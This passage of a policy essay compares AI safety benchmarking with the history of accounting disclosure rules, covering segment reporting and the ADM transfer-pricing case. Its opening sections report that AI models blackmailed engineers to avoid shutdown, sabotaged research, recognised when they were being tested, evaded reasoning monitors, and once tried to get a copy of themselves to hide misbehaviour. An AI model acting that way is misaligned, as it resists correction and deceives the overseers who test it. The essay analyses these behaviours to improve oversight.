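The researchers used a test that gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, wrote responses in which the model behaves well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They also tried a quite different set of training examples, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved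 on the test after training. Sizes are in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

| What the researchers trained the model on | Amount of training text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with responses that also discuss the ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
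| A larger set of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Two very different kinds of training, one on advice and one on scenarios like the test, produced about the same score. But the model trained on advice did better on a broader set of automated audits, which the training had not targeted. Training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour on those audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

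Something similar happened with a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the training scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Someone who saw only the blackmail score would have thought Sonnet 4.5 had little left to fix.

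This is strong evidence against relying on one fixed test, although it comes from one company and concerns a model's own conduct, not its resistance to people who want to misuse it. Kutasov and colleagues think training on the test makes sense for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, because fixing what the test measures fixes the problem. Training on the test becomes a problem when the test is a small sample of something much broader, as any common test of safety would have to be.

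Requiring companies by law to publish a score would give them more reason to train for it, and that training is becoming cheaper. Anthropic has had Claude train other models, without human direction, to do better on several public benchmarks for failures such as deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Anthropic did this to make the models safer, but a company could use the same automation to improve a required score at very little cost.

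### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better for testers than for customers. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The software could do this because the test followed a known pattern, and a standardized test of AI models has the same weakness if it rarely changes.

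In March, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of behavioural tests. OpenAI's models have since shown more of this awareness. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning contained many more mentions of being evaluated than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, reported another increase. In the highlights that Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI stated that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra" and was better in some tests at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning.

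The same highlights reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI is getting worse at alignment, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so an equal score would represent worse behaviour. That is plausible, but the available evidence doesn't settle it. OpenAI can count only the signs it detects that a model recognises a test. More signs could mean that the model recognises more tests, or that it writes the thought down more often. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests silently, so any count of visible signs is probably too low.

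Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. This is an important caveat to the fall from 48% to 0% on OpenAI's new test.

An improved score can be a reason for concern. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable knowledge of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

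This weakens the argument that a fixed method makes score changes meaningful, because the model's reaction to being tested can change even when the prompts, settings and scoring rules stay the same. The problem is most serious for safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusal training. A separate classifier that only scores text has less scope to behave differently during tests, but its results can still mislead if the test prompts are unlike those real attackers write.

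### What the remedies cost

People who run standardized tests know about these failures and have ways to reduce them, but most of these ways make it harder to compare this year's result with last year's.

Keeping test prompts secret disrupts continuity the least, because the same prompts can stay in use for longer. But a tester normally has to send the prompts to the company's servers, where the company could record them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot to prevent this, which Google began in August 2026 with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others. A Gemini Flash Lite model and the test prompts go into a sealed computing environment, where Google can't see the prompts and the testers can't see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Cryptographic checks let both sides confirm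 this.

Such a system can prevent a test from leaking, but it can't stop a company from training on similar prompts. AILuminate's 12,000 public practice prompts are designed to be similar to the secret ones. Secrecy also makes a change in the score harder to investigate, because outsiders can't read the prompts a model did worse on. And if a secret set does leak, nobody may know when, so the leak casts doubt on earlier scores as well as later ones.

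Rotation replaces some of the prompts before they go stale. MLCommons is building a system that retires prompts when the data show that they have stopped separating safer models from less safe ones. It draws on item response theory, a method that the makers of school and medical examinations use. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a prompt safely is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*s* − *d*)))

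where *s* is how safe the model is, *d* is how difficult the prompt is, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. When *s* equals *d*, the chance is 50%. When *s* is far above *d* for every model, they all pass, and the prompt is no longer useful.

Rotating test prompts can make an unchanged model look worse unless scores are adjusted for difficulty. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts, or 5%. The tester retires 200 prompts that every model passes and adds 200 harder ones, of which the model fails 40. Its failure rate is now 9%. Item response theory can put both results on one scale if enough prompts appear in both versions of the test. But the scale then depends on the prompts that have been in use longest, which are also the most likely to have leaked.

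Outside testers make it harder for a company to choose a flattering method. They can also repeat a measurement on successive models, as the UK AI Security Institute has done, but they depend on companies for access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. If METR received less next time, it could not repeat all of the same work, and the series would have a gap. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. A law could guarantee the same access each time and let testers publish without the company's approval.

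Replacing a test completely is the best answer to saturation, but it also disrupts continuity the most. When OpenAI built its new test of whether models exceed their permission, it preserved one comparison by running both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on it. If a company builds a new test for every model, however, it produces separate comparisons between successive models, which nobody can add together because each has its own scale.

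These remedies do little about evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise even a secret, newly written prompt as a test. METR concluded that someone has to check whether models are simply getting better at evading the company's monitoring. It thinks traditional pre-release tests can't do this, because the check requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

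## What happened when companies reported segments as managers see them?

In the late 1990s, US accounting rules for segment reporting switched from standardized measures to something close to internal metrics. Until then, a company that published separate results for its parts had to divide itself by industry and measure profit under common rules. From 1998, it had to publish the divisions and profit figures that its top manager used. Companies also had to restate earlier years under the new rule, so researchers can compare two versions of the same company's results for the same year.

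### From industries to managers' own segments

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) introduced Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 14 (SFAS 14) in 1976. It specified how to measure a segment's profit but defined "industry" so loosely that a company could describe everything it did as one industry and publish no breakdown. After years of complaints from analysts, the FASB replaced SFAS 14 in June 1997 with SFAS 131, which adopted the management approach.

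*Segment Reporting*, the release in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its own rules into line, explains how a company identifies its segments. An operating segment is a part of the business that can earn revenue and incur expenses, has its own financial results, and has those results regularly reviewed by the "chief operating decision maker" to judge performance and allocate resources. A segment generally needs its own figures in the accounts if it has 10% or more of the segments' combined revenue, profit or assets.

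| | SFAS 14 | SFAS 131 |
|---|---|---|
| How the company divides itself | By industry, with extra figures by region | By the parts its top decision maker reviews |
| Profit figure | Operating profit, under the same policies as the main accounts | Whichever measure the top decision maker uses |
| Shared operating costs | The company must divide them among the segments | The company divides them only if its internal figures do |
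| Profit by region | Yes | Only if the segments themselves are regions |
| Segment figures in interim reports | No | Yes |
| Link to the company's total profit | Reconciliation | Reconciliation |

SFAS 14 fixed the profit measure but gave companies a lot of freedom over where to draw the boundaries between segments. SFAS 131 instead based the boundaries on how the company actually ran itself, which an outsider could in principle check, and let the company choose the profit measure.

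This second freedom worried some people who had wanted the change. Pat McConnell, an analyst at Bear Stearns, belonged to the analysts' association that had first suggested the management approach. She was surprised that the FASB let segment figures depart from GAAP definitions. James Leisenring, one of the FASB's seven board members, voted against the standard largely because it left profit undefined. Some critics called the standard the "unstandard standard", according to *Managers' Segment Financial Reporting Choice* (Alfonso, Hollie and Yu, 2012).

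Most company managers who wrote to the FASB opposed the new approach for a different reason, fearing that competitors would exploit the details. *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits* (Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues, 2006) quotes a letter from Matrix Service Company, which warned that the rule would virtually disclose its "entire pricing structure" to competitors. The FASB responded by changing the conditions for merging segments, adding minimum sizes and altering some of the required items.

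IBM, the best-known example of the change, had reported its whole business as a single industry segment under SFAS 14. Its income statement showed the revenue and direct costs of hardware, software and services, but not the full profit of each business. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003) describes how IBM restated that segment as seven under SFAS 131. Three covered hardware (technology, personal systems and servers), and the others covered services, software, financing and enterprise investments. Shareholders could now see a profit figure for each segment.

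The management approach later spread from the United States to Europe, Australia and many other places. In 1997 the international standard setter chose a different method, which divided companies by the risks and returns of their activities. Its successor adopted the management approach in IFRS 8, which took effect in 2009 and closely follows SFAS 131.

### What readers gained

To measure the effect of SFAS 131, Berger and Hann compared the figures companies had originally published for a year, usually 1997, with the restated figures for that same year in the companies' first reports under the new rule. They collected the restated figures by hand. They compared figures for the same year because a company might have bought or sold a division between 1997 and 1998. They also dropped the 20% of companies whose segments added up to noticeably different totals in the two versions, because something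 other than the rule had probably changed. This left 2,999 companies.

| Same companies, same year | Under SFAS 14 | Under SFAS 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting more than one segment | 664 (22%) | 1,207 (40%) |
| Average number of segments | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| Average number of loss-making segments | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Estimated transfers between segments, as a share of the company's market value | 1.6% | 2.2% |

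Almost a quarter of the companies that had reported a single segment turned out to have several. Fewer than 2% of all companies reported fewer segments than before. The number of loss-making segments rose by 45%, compared with 27% for segments overall, so the old reports had hidden many losses inside profitable totals. The last row is an estimate of how much of one segment's investment the other segments funded. Even after the change, 60% of the companies still reported one segment, though some of them were in only one business.

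Smaller studies found the same pattern. Herrmann and Thomas (2000), as summarised by Berger and Hann, found that about two-thirds of 100 companies changed how they defined their segments. The other third had apparently been reporting along internal lines already. In *Segment Disclosures under SFAS No. 131*, Street, Nichols and Gray (2000) compared the 1997 and 1998 reports of large US companies and found that segment figures had become more consistent with the rest of the annual report. Consistency is a useful check because a company that describes four businesses to its shareholders but reports one segment is probably hiding something. Street and her colleagues were still concerned about a "significant minority" of companies.

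Counting segments misses part of the effect on large companies that had always reported several. Ettredge and colleagues found that most of these companies reported the same number of segments as before, or fewer, but the gap between the most and least profitable segments widened. The gap also became more closely related to what one would expect from the companies' industries, which the researchers estimated using companies that operated in only one industry. The new boundaries had apparently separated strong businesses from weak ones that the old segments had combined.

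### What analysts already knew

A new disclosure is worth little if its readers already have the information. To find out whether readers already had it, Berger and Hann made simple forecasts from the old and new segment figures. They assumed each segment's revenue would grow at its industry's rate and its profit margin would stay the same, then added up the segments' profits.

Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million and a profit of $10 million, and reports a single segment in an industry growing by 5%. Its forecast profit is $10.5 million. The new figures show that the company has two businesses. One has revenue of $80 million, a 20% margin and 5% growth, so its forecast profit is $16.8 million. The other has revenue of $20 million, loses 30 cents on every dollar of sales and is in an industry growing by 50%, so its forecast loss is $9 million. The company's new forecast profit is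 $7.8 million.

Berger and Hann then examined predictions that professional analysts had made before the new figures came out. Those predictions were related at least as closely to forecasts based on the new figures as to forecasts based on the old ones. Analysts had evidently already worked out part of the breakdown, perhaps by talking to managers.

Analysts had not already worked out all of the information in the new segment reports. At companies whose segments changed, the average error in analysts' earnings forecasts fell from 2.41% of the share price to 1.94% after the first reports under SFAS 131, or from about $1.21 to $0.97 for a $50 share. At companies whose segments stayed the same, the average error rose from 2.98% to 3.26%, which could be chance. Revenue forecasts did not improve significantly. Berger and Hann suggest that analysts may already have known most of the revenue figures,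 which companies define in more similar ways.

Investors seem to have been least aware of the bad news. In the year before the restated figures came out, shares in companies whose new figures implied lower revenue and lower earnings did about 15% worse than those of similar companies. Shares in companies with good news did not do significantly better. *Essays on Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosure*, a doctoral dissertation, also found that after SFAS 131, the share prices of companies that had previously merged their segments reflected future earnings sooner.

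The new figures may also have changed how companies behaved. The more the new rule increased a company's reported transfers between segments, the more the company cut its actual transfers in the year before its first report. Berger and Hann interpret this as a sign of better monitoring by outsiders. Managers had a reason to cut transfers if they knew shareholders would soon see one division paying for another.

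Despite these benefits, other studies of forecasts had less favourable results. Botosan and Stanford (2005), in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures*, studied companies that had reported a single segment until SFAS 131 made them report several. They found that analysts relied more on public information about these companies after the change, but found weak evidence that analysts' average forecast became slightly less accurate. *The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting* found no link between the later switch to IFRS 8 and the quality of analysts' forecasts or the number of analysts following a company.

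Berger and Hann also found that, for companies that reported more segments, the new figures made simple forecasts of revenue a little more accurate but made those of earnings less accurate. They suggest that the lack of a definition of profit may be to blame. Professional analysts could adjust for each company's way of measuring profit, while a simple formula treated every company's profit as the same thing.

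### What happened to comparability

Suppose two companies each sell $100 million of printers, spend $20 million on research and spend $70 million on everything else. One company's managers charge research to the printer division, so it reports a profit of $10 million. The other's managers treat research as a head office cost, so their printer division reports $30 million. Both figures comply with SFAS 131, and they differ only because the companies keep their internal accounts differently.

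Edmonds, Smith and Stallings (2018), in *Financial statement comparability and segment disclosure*, tested whether comparability between companies fell after the change. They used a measure that De Franco and colleagues had developed in 2011. It treats a company's accounts as a machine that turns economic events into reported earnings, and asks how far two companies' machines would give different results for the same events. The share return stands in for the events. For each company, a researcher uses past quarters to fit a line

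earnings = *a* + *b* × return

and then puts one company's returns through both companies' lines. Comparability is the average gap between the two answers, with a minus sign so that a higher score means more comparable. If company A's line is 1% + 0.1 × return and company B's is 1% + 0.2 × return, a 10% return gives earnings of 2% of market value under A's accounting and 3% under B's. The gap for that quarter is one percentage point.

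Comparability fell after companies adopted SFAS 131, and reporting more segments was associated with a larger fall. Edmonds and colleagues found that redrawing segments along management lines made the fall slightly smaller. This is fairly indirect evidence about segment figures, because De Franco and colleagues designed the comparability measure for whole-company earnings, and SFAS 131 did not change those earnings.

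Hinson, Tucker and Weng (2019), in *The tradeoff between relevance and comparability in segment reporting*, examined segment profits directly, measuring separately how much the rule changed the relevance and the comparability of each company's segment reporting. Among the companies the rule affected, relevance rose and the comparability of segment profits fell a lot. Neither changed much in a benchmark group.

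Hinson and colleagues then looked at how much analysts' forecasts improved when segment figures came out. Compared with the benchmark group, the affected companies' figures did no more to reduce forecast errors under the new rule than under the old one, but they did more to bring analysts' forecasts closer together. Hinson and colleagues conclude that the figures became more useful for making decisions, despite being less comparable. That conclusion seems generous, because analysts who agree more without being more accurate may just be relying on the same published number.

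This result does not directly contradict the improvement that Berger and Hann found, because they measured the size of analysts' errors in the year before and the year after the change, whereas Hinson and colleagues measured how much the errors shrank around each disclosure. The fairest reading of all these studies is that SFAS 131 gave analysts much more information but made their forecasts at most somewhat better.

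Comparability across years has fared better, because SFAS 131 requires a company that reorganises in a way that changes its segments to recast earlier periods to match, unless that is impracticable. For example, if a company moves a product line with $30 million of sales from a segment with $100 million to one with $50 million, the first segment would appear to shrink by 30% and the second to grow by 60%. Recasting removes these apparent changes by restating the previous year's figures as $70 million and $80 million.

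Recasting earlier figures has limits. When companies adopted SFAS 131, they restated at least two earlier years. This gave readers a comparable series of at least three years, but anyone with a longer series had to reconcile the older figures with the restated ones. The SEC's release ties recasting to changes in a company's organisation. If a company keeps the same segments and changes only how it measures their profit, the release mentions describing the change in interim reports.

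A company can hide a problem by changing its segments, even if it properly recasts its earlier figures to match. Early in 2001, the energy company Enron moved much of its heavily promoted retail business into its much larger wholesale segment. According to the SEC's complaint, which Alfonso and colleagues quote, Enron did this to conceal hundreds of millions of dollars of retail losses. If Enron had recast every earlier quarter, the wholesale figures would have been comparable from year to year, but readers still would not have seen the retail losses.

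### Merging segments

Enron wanted to hide a loss, but companies may also want to hide unusually high profits, which attract competitors once they find out. Botosan and Stanford found that companies that had claimed to have a single segment under SFAS 14 had mostly been hiding profitable operations in industries with less competition than their main business. They found no evidence that these companies had been masking poor performance. Some had made themselves look worse than their competitors, when they weren't, by hiding their best businesses.

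Other researchers did link the merging of segments to poor performance. According to Alfonso and colleagues, a later study by Berger and Hann found that before SFAS 131, companies whose managers were more likely to put their own interests ahead of the owners' tended not to disclose their least profitable segments.

The best data on this question come from confidential figures that the US Census Bureau collects from individual factories. Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011), in *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, grouped each company's factories by industry and checked whether each group appeared as a segment in the published accounts or had been merged into a larger one. Companies were more likely to merge a group when separate figures would have helped competitors or exposed poor management, and when the rules gave them more freedom to do so. Both motives influenced this choice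 at companies that published several segments. At companies that published only one, the researchers found no evidence that managers were hiding poor management, which agrees with Botosan and Stanford's result.

SFAS 131 reduced this freedom but did not remove it. A company can still combine two operating segments if they have similar economic characteristics, and the company makes the first judgment about whether they do. Ettredge and colleagues found that companies with more to fear from competitors reported smaller differences in profit between their segments, and this tendency was about as strong after SFAS 131 as before. The fear may have been exaggerated. Berger and Hann, in a study that Ettredge and colleagues discuss, found only weak evidence that profits suffered at companies that had revealed more segments, although competitors may have needed more time to respond.

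The management approach also let companies with product-based segments stop publishing profit by region, which SFAS 14 had required. *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure* compares multinationals that stopped with those that continued. After SFAS 131, the companies that stopped increased their foreign sales faster, earned lower profit margins abroad and had lower market values. The two groups did not differ in these ways before SFAS 131, or in their domestic business. Companies chose whether to stop, so the missing figures may not have caused the poor results. But the timing suggests that some managers expanded abroad more freely once shareholders could no longer see what the company earned there.

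### Moving costs to head office

Some operating costs, such as those of a computer system that several segments share, do not belong to any one segment. SFAS 14 required companies to divide these costs among their segments. Under SFAS 131, a company can leave them unallocated if its internal reports do.

The table shows how this could make a segment look more profitable. The company moves $10 million of costs from segment A to head office, and nothing else changes.

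| $ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of segment A | 50 | 60 |
| Profit of segments B and C | 70 | 70 |
| Unallocated costs | −25 | −35 |
| Company profit | 95 | 95 |

A reader who looks only at segment A would think it had improved by 20%. A careful reader can see a warning in the reconciliation, where the unallocated line has grown by the same $10 million, but can't tell from it which segment used to bear the cost.

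Published reconciliations vary in how much they explain. In 2010, the segments of the manufacturer Dover Corporation together earned more than the company as a whole. In its reconciliation, Dover attributed the difference to corporate expenses, interest and taxes. The machinery maker Caterpillar said in its 1998 report that its segment figures were of limited use to readers, and it did not give the details of the reconciliation. By 2010 it was publishing a full reconciliation, although it still had doubts about the segment figures.

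Alfonso and colleagues studied these gaps between segment and company profits in a large set of reports. Companies with signs of weak control over managers were more likely than others to report no gap, and where there was a gap, their segments were more likely to add up to less than the company's profit. If self-interested managers routinely moved costs to head office, their segments should add up to more. Moving costs this way is an obvious opportunity for manipulation, but the study offers little evidence that it is a common one.

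### Setting prices between segments

A company's segments often sell to each other, and the price determines which of them makes the profit. In January 2026 the SEC settled a case against Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), a large agricultural company, over the prices used in such sales. The facts below come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026). ADM and the two executives settled without admitting or denying the findings.

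ADM had three segments. Two of them processed crops, and the smallest, Nutrition, made ingredients for food and animal feed. ADM promoted Nutrition to investors as an important source of growth and repeatedly predicted that the segment's profit would rise by 15% to 20% a year. It also stated in its accounts that its segments sold to each other at approximately market prices.

When Nutrition was about to miss its targets, executives looked for ways to move profit into it from the other two segments. They usually changed the price of something Nutrition bought from those segments, sometimes after the sale. The largest adjustment involved "white flake", an agricultural product that Nutrition bought from one of the crop segments. In late 2020, the commodity used to make it became much more expensive. Executives arranged a $20.7 million rebate for 2021 rather than lower the forecast. One executive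 disliked the word "rebate" because it sounded like a gift, and a colleague suggested "risk sharing".

| Year | Profit moved to Nutrition | Reported growth in Nutrition's profit | Growth without the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.7 million | 23% | The SEC gives no figure |
| 2021 | $20.7 million | 20% | 17% |
| 2022 | $9.1 million | 7% | 5% |

These sums were small for a segment that expected to earn more than $700 million in 2022. They mattered because investors were watching the growth rate, which a small change in one year's profit can greatly affect. Without the rebate, the segment would have missed the 20% target in 2021. ADM's shares fell 24% on the first trading day after it announced an internal investigation in January 2024. The company later corrected its segment figures and paid a $40 million penalty. The Justice Department closed its own investigation without criminal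 charges, according to Reuters' *ADM to pay $40 million in U.S. SEC settlement, avoids criminal charges* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that a third executive, former finance chief Vikram Luthar, still faced fraud charges.

The ADM case weakens the argument that managers have an incentive to keep the figures they use accurate. Managers used the Nutrition segment's profit themselves, but it also helped determine bonuses across the company, so executives in the segments that gave up profit also gained if Nutrition hit its target. Once investors relied on the figure and pay depended on it, managers had strong reasons to distort it inside the company as well as outside.

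### Checking segments against the reports managers receive

Under SFAS 131, the SEC can ask what documents a company's top decision maker receives and compare them with the published figures. The earlier rule, SFAS 14, provided no such documents for comparison. The SEC could dispute whether two businesses belonged to the same industry, but that was largely a matter of opinion.

Alfonso and colleagues describe how SEC staff have compared published segments with public material, such as analysts' reports and managers' press interviews. If a chief executive tells a journalist about the company's five businesses but the accounts have two segments, the staff can ask why. They may also challenge a company for not treating part of its business as a segment when the top decision maker receives that part's results at least every quarter. On a few occasions, when the published segments seemed unrealistic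 or conflicted with the decision maker's public statements, the staff asked for all the reports that person received. When the evidence pointed to different or additional segments, companies had to amend their filings.

The check depends on what is in the reports. A chief executive who doesn't want to publish a struggling division's results can ask for them less often, or discuss them in a meeting with no papers. Running a large division without regular figures is difficult, and the company would have to keep doing it for as long as it wanted to conceal the results. Still, any rule that defines the duty to disclose by what managers look at has this weakness.

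Comparing documents would also have done little to expose ADM. The profit ADM published for Nutrition already included the rebates, and so did the internal results that counted towards bonuses, so the two would have matched. The SEC had a case because ADM had promised that its segments charged each other roughly market prices. Investigators could look for evidence that an unrelated buyer would have received the same rebate, and ADM had none. Comparing a published figure with internal reports can show that managers used the same figure, but checking whether it is right requires a standard from outside the company.

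The FASB has since strengthened both kinds of check. Accounting Standards Update 2023-07, issued in November 2023, requires companies to publish the significant expenses of each segment that are regularly reported to the top decision maker, give that person's job title, and explain how he or she uses the profit figures. Companies with only one segment must make the same disclosures. Companies can still choose their own profit measure, as the FASB has allowed since 1997. If managers use several measures of a segment's profit, the company may publish more than one, but it must include the one closest to GAAP. Companies first applied these requirements in their annual reports for 2024, so the record of how well they work is still short.

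### What carries over to AI safety

The accounting record gives good reason to expect that AI companies would reveal more if they had to publish the breakdown their managers use, since a quarter of "single-segment" companies turned out to have several segments. It also suggests that AI companies would use their discretion over how to group products. A company could combine a well-protected chat app with a poorly protected service for developers, as Enron combined two businesses, and report a respectable average for both. Rules on recasting past figures and inspecting internal reports could apply to AI companies with little change, because they require good records but not figures in dollars. The protection that carries over least is the requirement that segment profits add up to a company total, because safety figures have no such total. When ADM moved profit into its Nutrition segment, the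 same amount had to disappear from another segment, but an AI company that narrows its definition of a harmful request can lower its failure rate without making any other published figure worse. Analysts could also partly correct for odd profit measures because they knew a lot about the companies' products, prices and competitors, whereas outsiders know very little about the attacks that a safeguard misses. An AI company's internal metrics would therefore need more outside checking than segment profits do, even if its managers were no more inclined than ADM's to make their results look better.

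## What do companies do with earnings measures they define themselves?

Under the segment rules, a company must publish the profit figure its top manager uses, but it can choose whether to publish "adjusted" (non-GAAP) earnings. It also decides which items to add to or remove from the GAAP figure, though since 2003 the SEC's Regulation G has required it to publish a reconciliation of the two figures. Managers don't have to use the adjusted figure themselves, so it may not be an internal management metric.

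### How a loss becomes a profit

The two companies in this table have identical accounts. Each closed a factory during the year, which cost $35 million in severance and other restructuring expenses, and each paid its staff partly in shares, worth $20 million.

| $ million | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | 500 |
| Ordinary costs | −470 | −470 |
| Restructuring | −35 | −35 |
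| Pay in shares | −20 | −20 |
| **GAAP result** | **−25** | **−25** |
| Restructuring added back | 35 | 35 |
| Pay in shares added back | 20 | 0 |
| **Adjusted result** | **30** | **10** |

Both companies lost money under GAAP but report an adjusted profit, and Company A's is three times as large as Company B's. Few companies close a factory every year, so a figure without restructuring costs may be a better guide to next year's profit. Company A leaves out pay in shares because it uses no cash. But that pay reduces the existing owners' share of the business, and staff will expect more shares next year, so Company B treats it as an ordinary cost. A reader with both reconciliations can compare the two companies by subtracting $20 million from Company A's figure.

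In the last quarter of 2001, the telephone company AT&T turned a loss of 39 cents per share into an adjusted profit of 5 cents by excluding some costs. The adjusted profit beat analysts' forecast of 4 cents. *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, 2003) describes the press release ("pro forma" is an older name for adjusted earnings). AT&T put the 5 cents in the headline, briefly described the excluded costs on the fifth page and printed the GAAP income statement on page 17.

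Most large US companies now publish figures like this. Calcbench's *2025 Non-GAAP Adjustments Report Is Here* (2025) found that 351 companies in the S&P 500 reported adjusted net income or earnings per share for 2024. They made 2,249 adjustments worth $304 billion, and nearly 90% of the companies reported a figure above the GAAP one. The higher figures don't prove manipulation. *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Information in the Presence of Transitory Gains* (Curtis, McVay and Whipple, 2014) points out that GAAP itself makes unusual losses more common than unusual gains, because companies have to record some possible losses in advance but can't do the same with possible gains.

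Companies exclude many different things from the earnings measures they define. *A Decade Later* (Ashby, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines exclusions collected by hand from 550 quarterly results between 2003 and 2023. From 2013 onwards, 38.5% of the results left out amortization of intangible assets, which spreads the cost of things like patents and customer lists over several years. About a third left out restructuring costs, and about a third pay in shares. In 38.5% of the results, the company excluded something too unusual to fit any of the paper's categories.

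### Evidence that adjusted figures inform

Managers say adjusted earnings are a better guide to a company's future because they leave out costs that won't recur or that use no cash. Critics, including a chief accountant of the SEC who nicknamed adjusted earnings "earnings before the bad stuff", think companies leave out whatever makes them look bad.

Researchers usually test the managers' claim with an equation of this form:

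future performance = *a* + *b* × adjusted earnings + *c* × excluded items + other factors

Excluded costs count as negative numbers here. If they really are one-off or irrelevant, they should have no predictive value, and *c* should be close to zero. The larger *c* is, the more the excluded costs persist, and the weaker the reason for excluding them.

For 2013 to 2023, Ashby and colleagues found that each dollar of adjusted earnings in a quarter was associated with $2.84 of operating earnings over the next four quarters. Each dollar of excluded costs was associated with 64 cents less, whereas a cost that recurred in full every quarter would reduce earnings by $4. For cash flow, the figures were $2.56 and 27 cents. The excluded costs therefore did predict lower future results, but adjusted earnings were 4.4 to 9.4 times as persistent. Adjusted earnings are generally a good choice for predicting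 next year's results from a single number.

This seems to hold even for companies whose own measures turn a loss into a profit, which look the most suspicious. *An Empirical Investigation of Non-GAAP Exclusion Quality Indicators* (Davidson, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) cites Leung and Veenman's finding that adjusted earnings predicted future performance well at companies with GAAP losses. Large one-off costs often caused those losses.

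Adjusted revenue is a clearer test of companies' motives than adjusted profit, because revenue includes no awkward expenses to remove. *The Determinants and Informativeness of Non-GAAP Revenue Disclosures* (Campbell, Gee and Wiebe, 2022) found that companies disclose it mainly when their GAAP revenue is not comparable with earlier periods. For example, if a US company sells €100 million of goods in Germany two years running and the euro falls from $1.20 to $1.08, its GAAP revenue drops from $120 million to $108 million. At constant exchange rates, its revenue stays at $120 million, which correctly shows that customers bought as much as before. Similarly, if an AI company launched a product that attracted far more attempts at misuse, it could report its safeguards' failure rate with and without that product.

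Adjusted earnings may also be easier to compare between companies. Black, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found in *Non-GAAP Earnings* that companies' adjustments made their earnings more comparable than GAAP earnings. Adjustments made Company A and Company B harder to compare, but those two had identical accounts, and most pairs of companies don't. If a third company had the same business but closed no factory, its GAAP result would be $35 million better than theirs for a reason that has little to do with how well the business is doing. Removing the restructuring costs closes that gap.

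Ciesielski and Henry (2017) had been more pessimistic in *Accounting's Tower of Babel*, concluding that adjusted earnings lack comparability and that companies don't disclose enough for readers to restore it. Jack Ciesielski is an author of both papers. The two findings are compatible, because adjusted figures can be more comparable than GAAP figures on average and still differ too much for a reader to compare two companies' figures without checking the definitions.

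The benefits of adjusted earnings seem to depend on how well companies explain their adjustments. *When adjusted earnings make for smarter deals* (Chen, 2026) reports that high-quality, transparent adjusted earnings narrow the gap between what insiders and outsiders know and lead to better acquisitions.

### Evidence that they flatter

Doyle and colleagues examined 143,462 quarterly results from 1988 to 1999 and the cash each company's operations produced over the following three years. They separated "special items", such as restructuring costs and write-downs, from everything else a company had excluded from its earnings measure. These other exclusions included pay in shares at Amazon, legal settlements at General Motors and the running losses of shops that a supermarket chain planned to close.

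| One dollar, in a single quarter, of | Went with this change in operating cash flow over three years |
|---|---|
| Adjusted earnings | $7.90 more |
| All excluded costs | $3.33 less |
| Excluded costs other than special items | $6.42 less |

Special items generally had no relation to future cash flow, so companies had good reason to exclude them. The other costs they excluded predicted cash flow almost as well as adjusted earnings did. At AT&T, these other costs made up 26 of the 44 cents in exclusions that turned its loss into a profit.

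Investors did not fully account for the excluded costs. An investor who bought shares in the tenth of companies with the lowest "other" exclusions, and bet against the tenth with the highest, would have earned an average of 29.9% over three years. This strategy would not have earned that profit if share prices had already reflected the costs.

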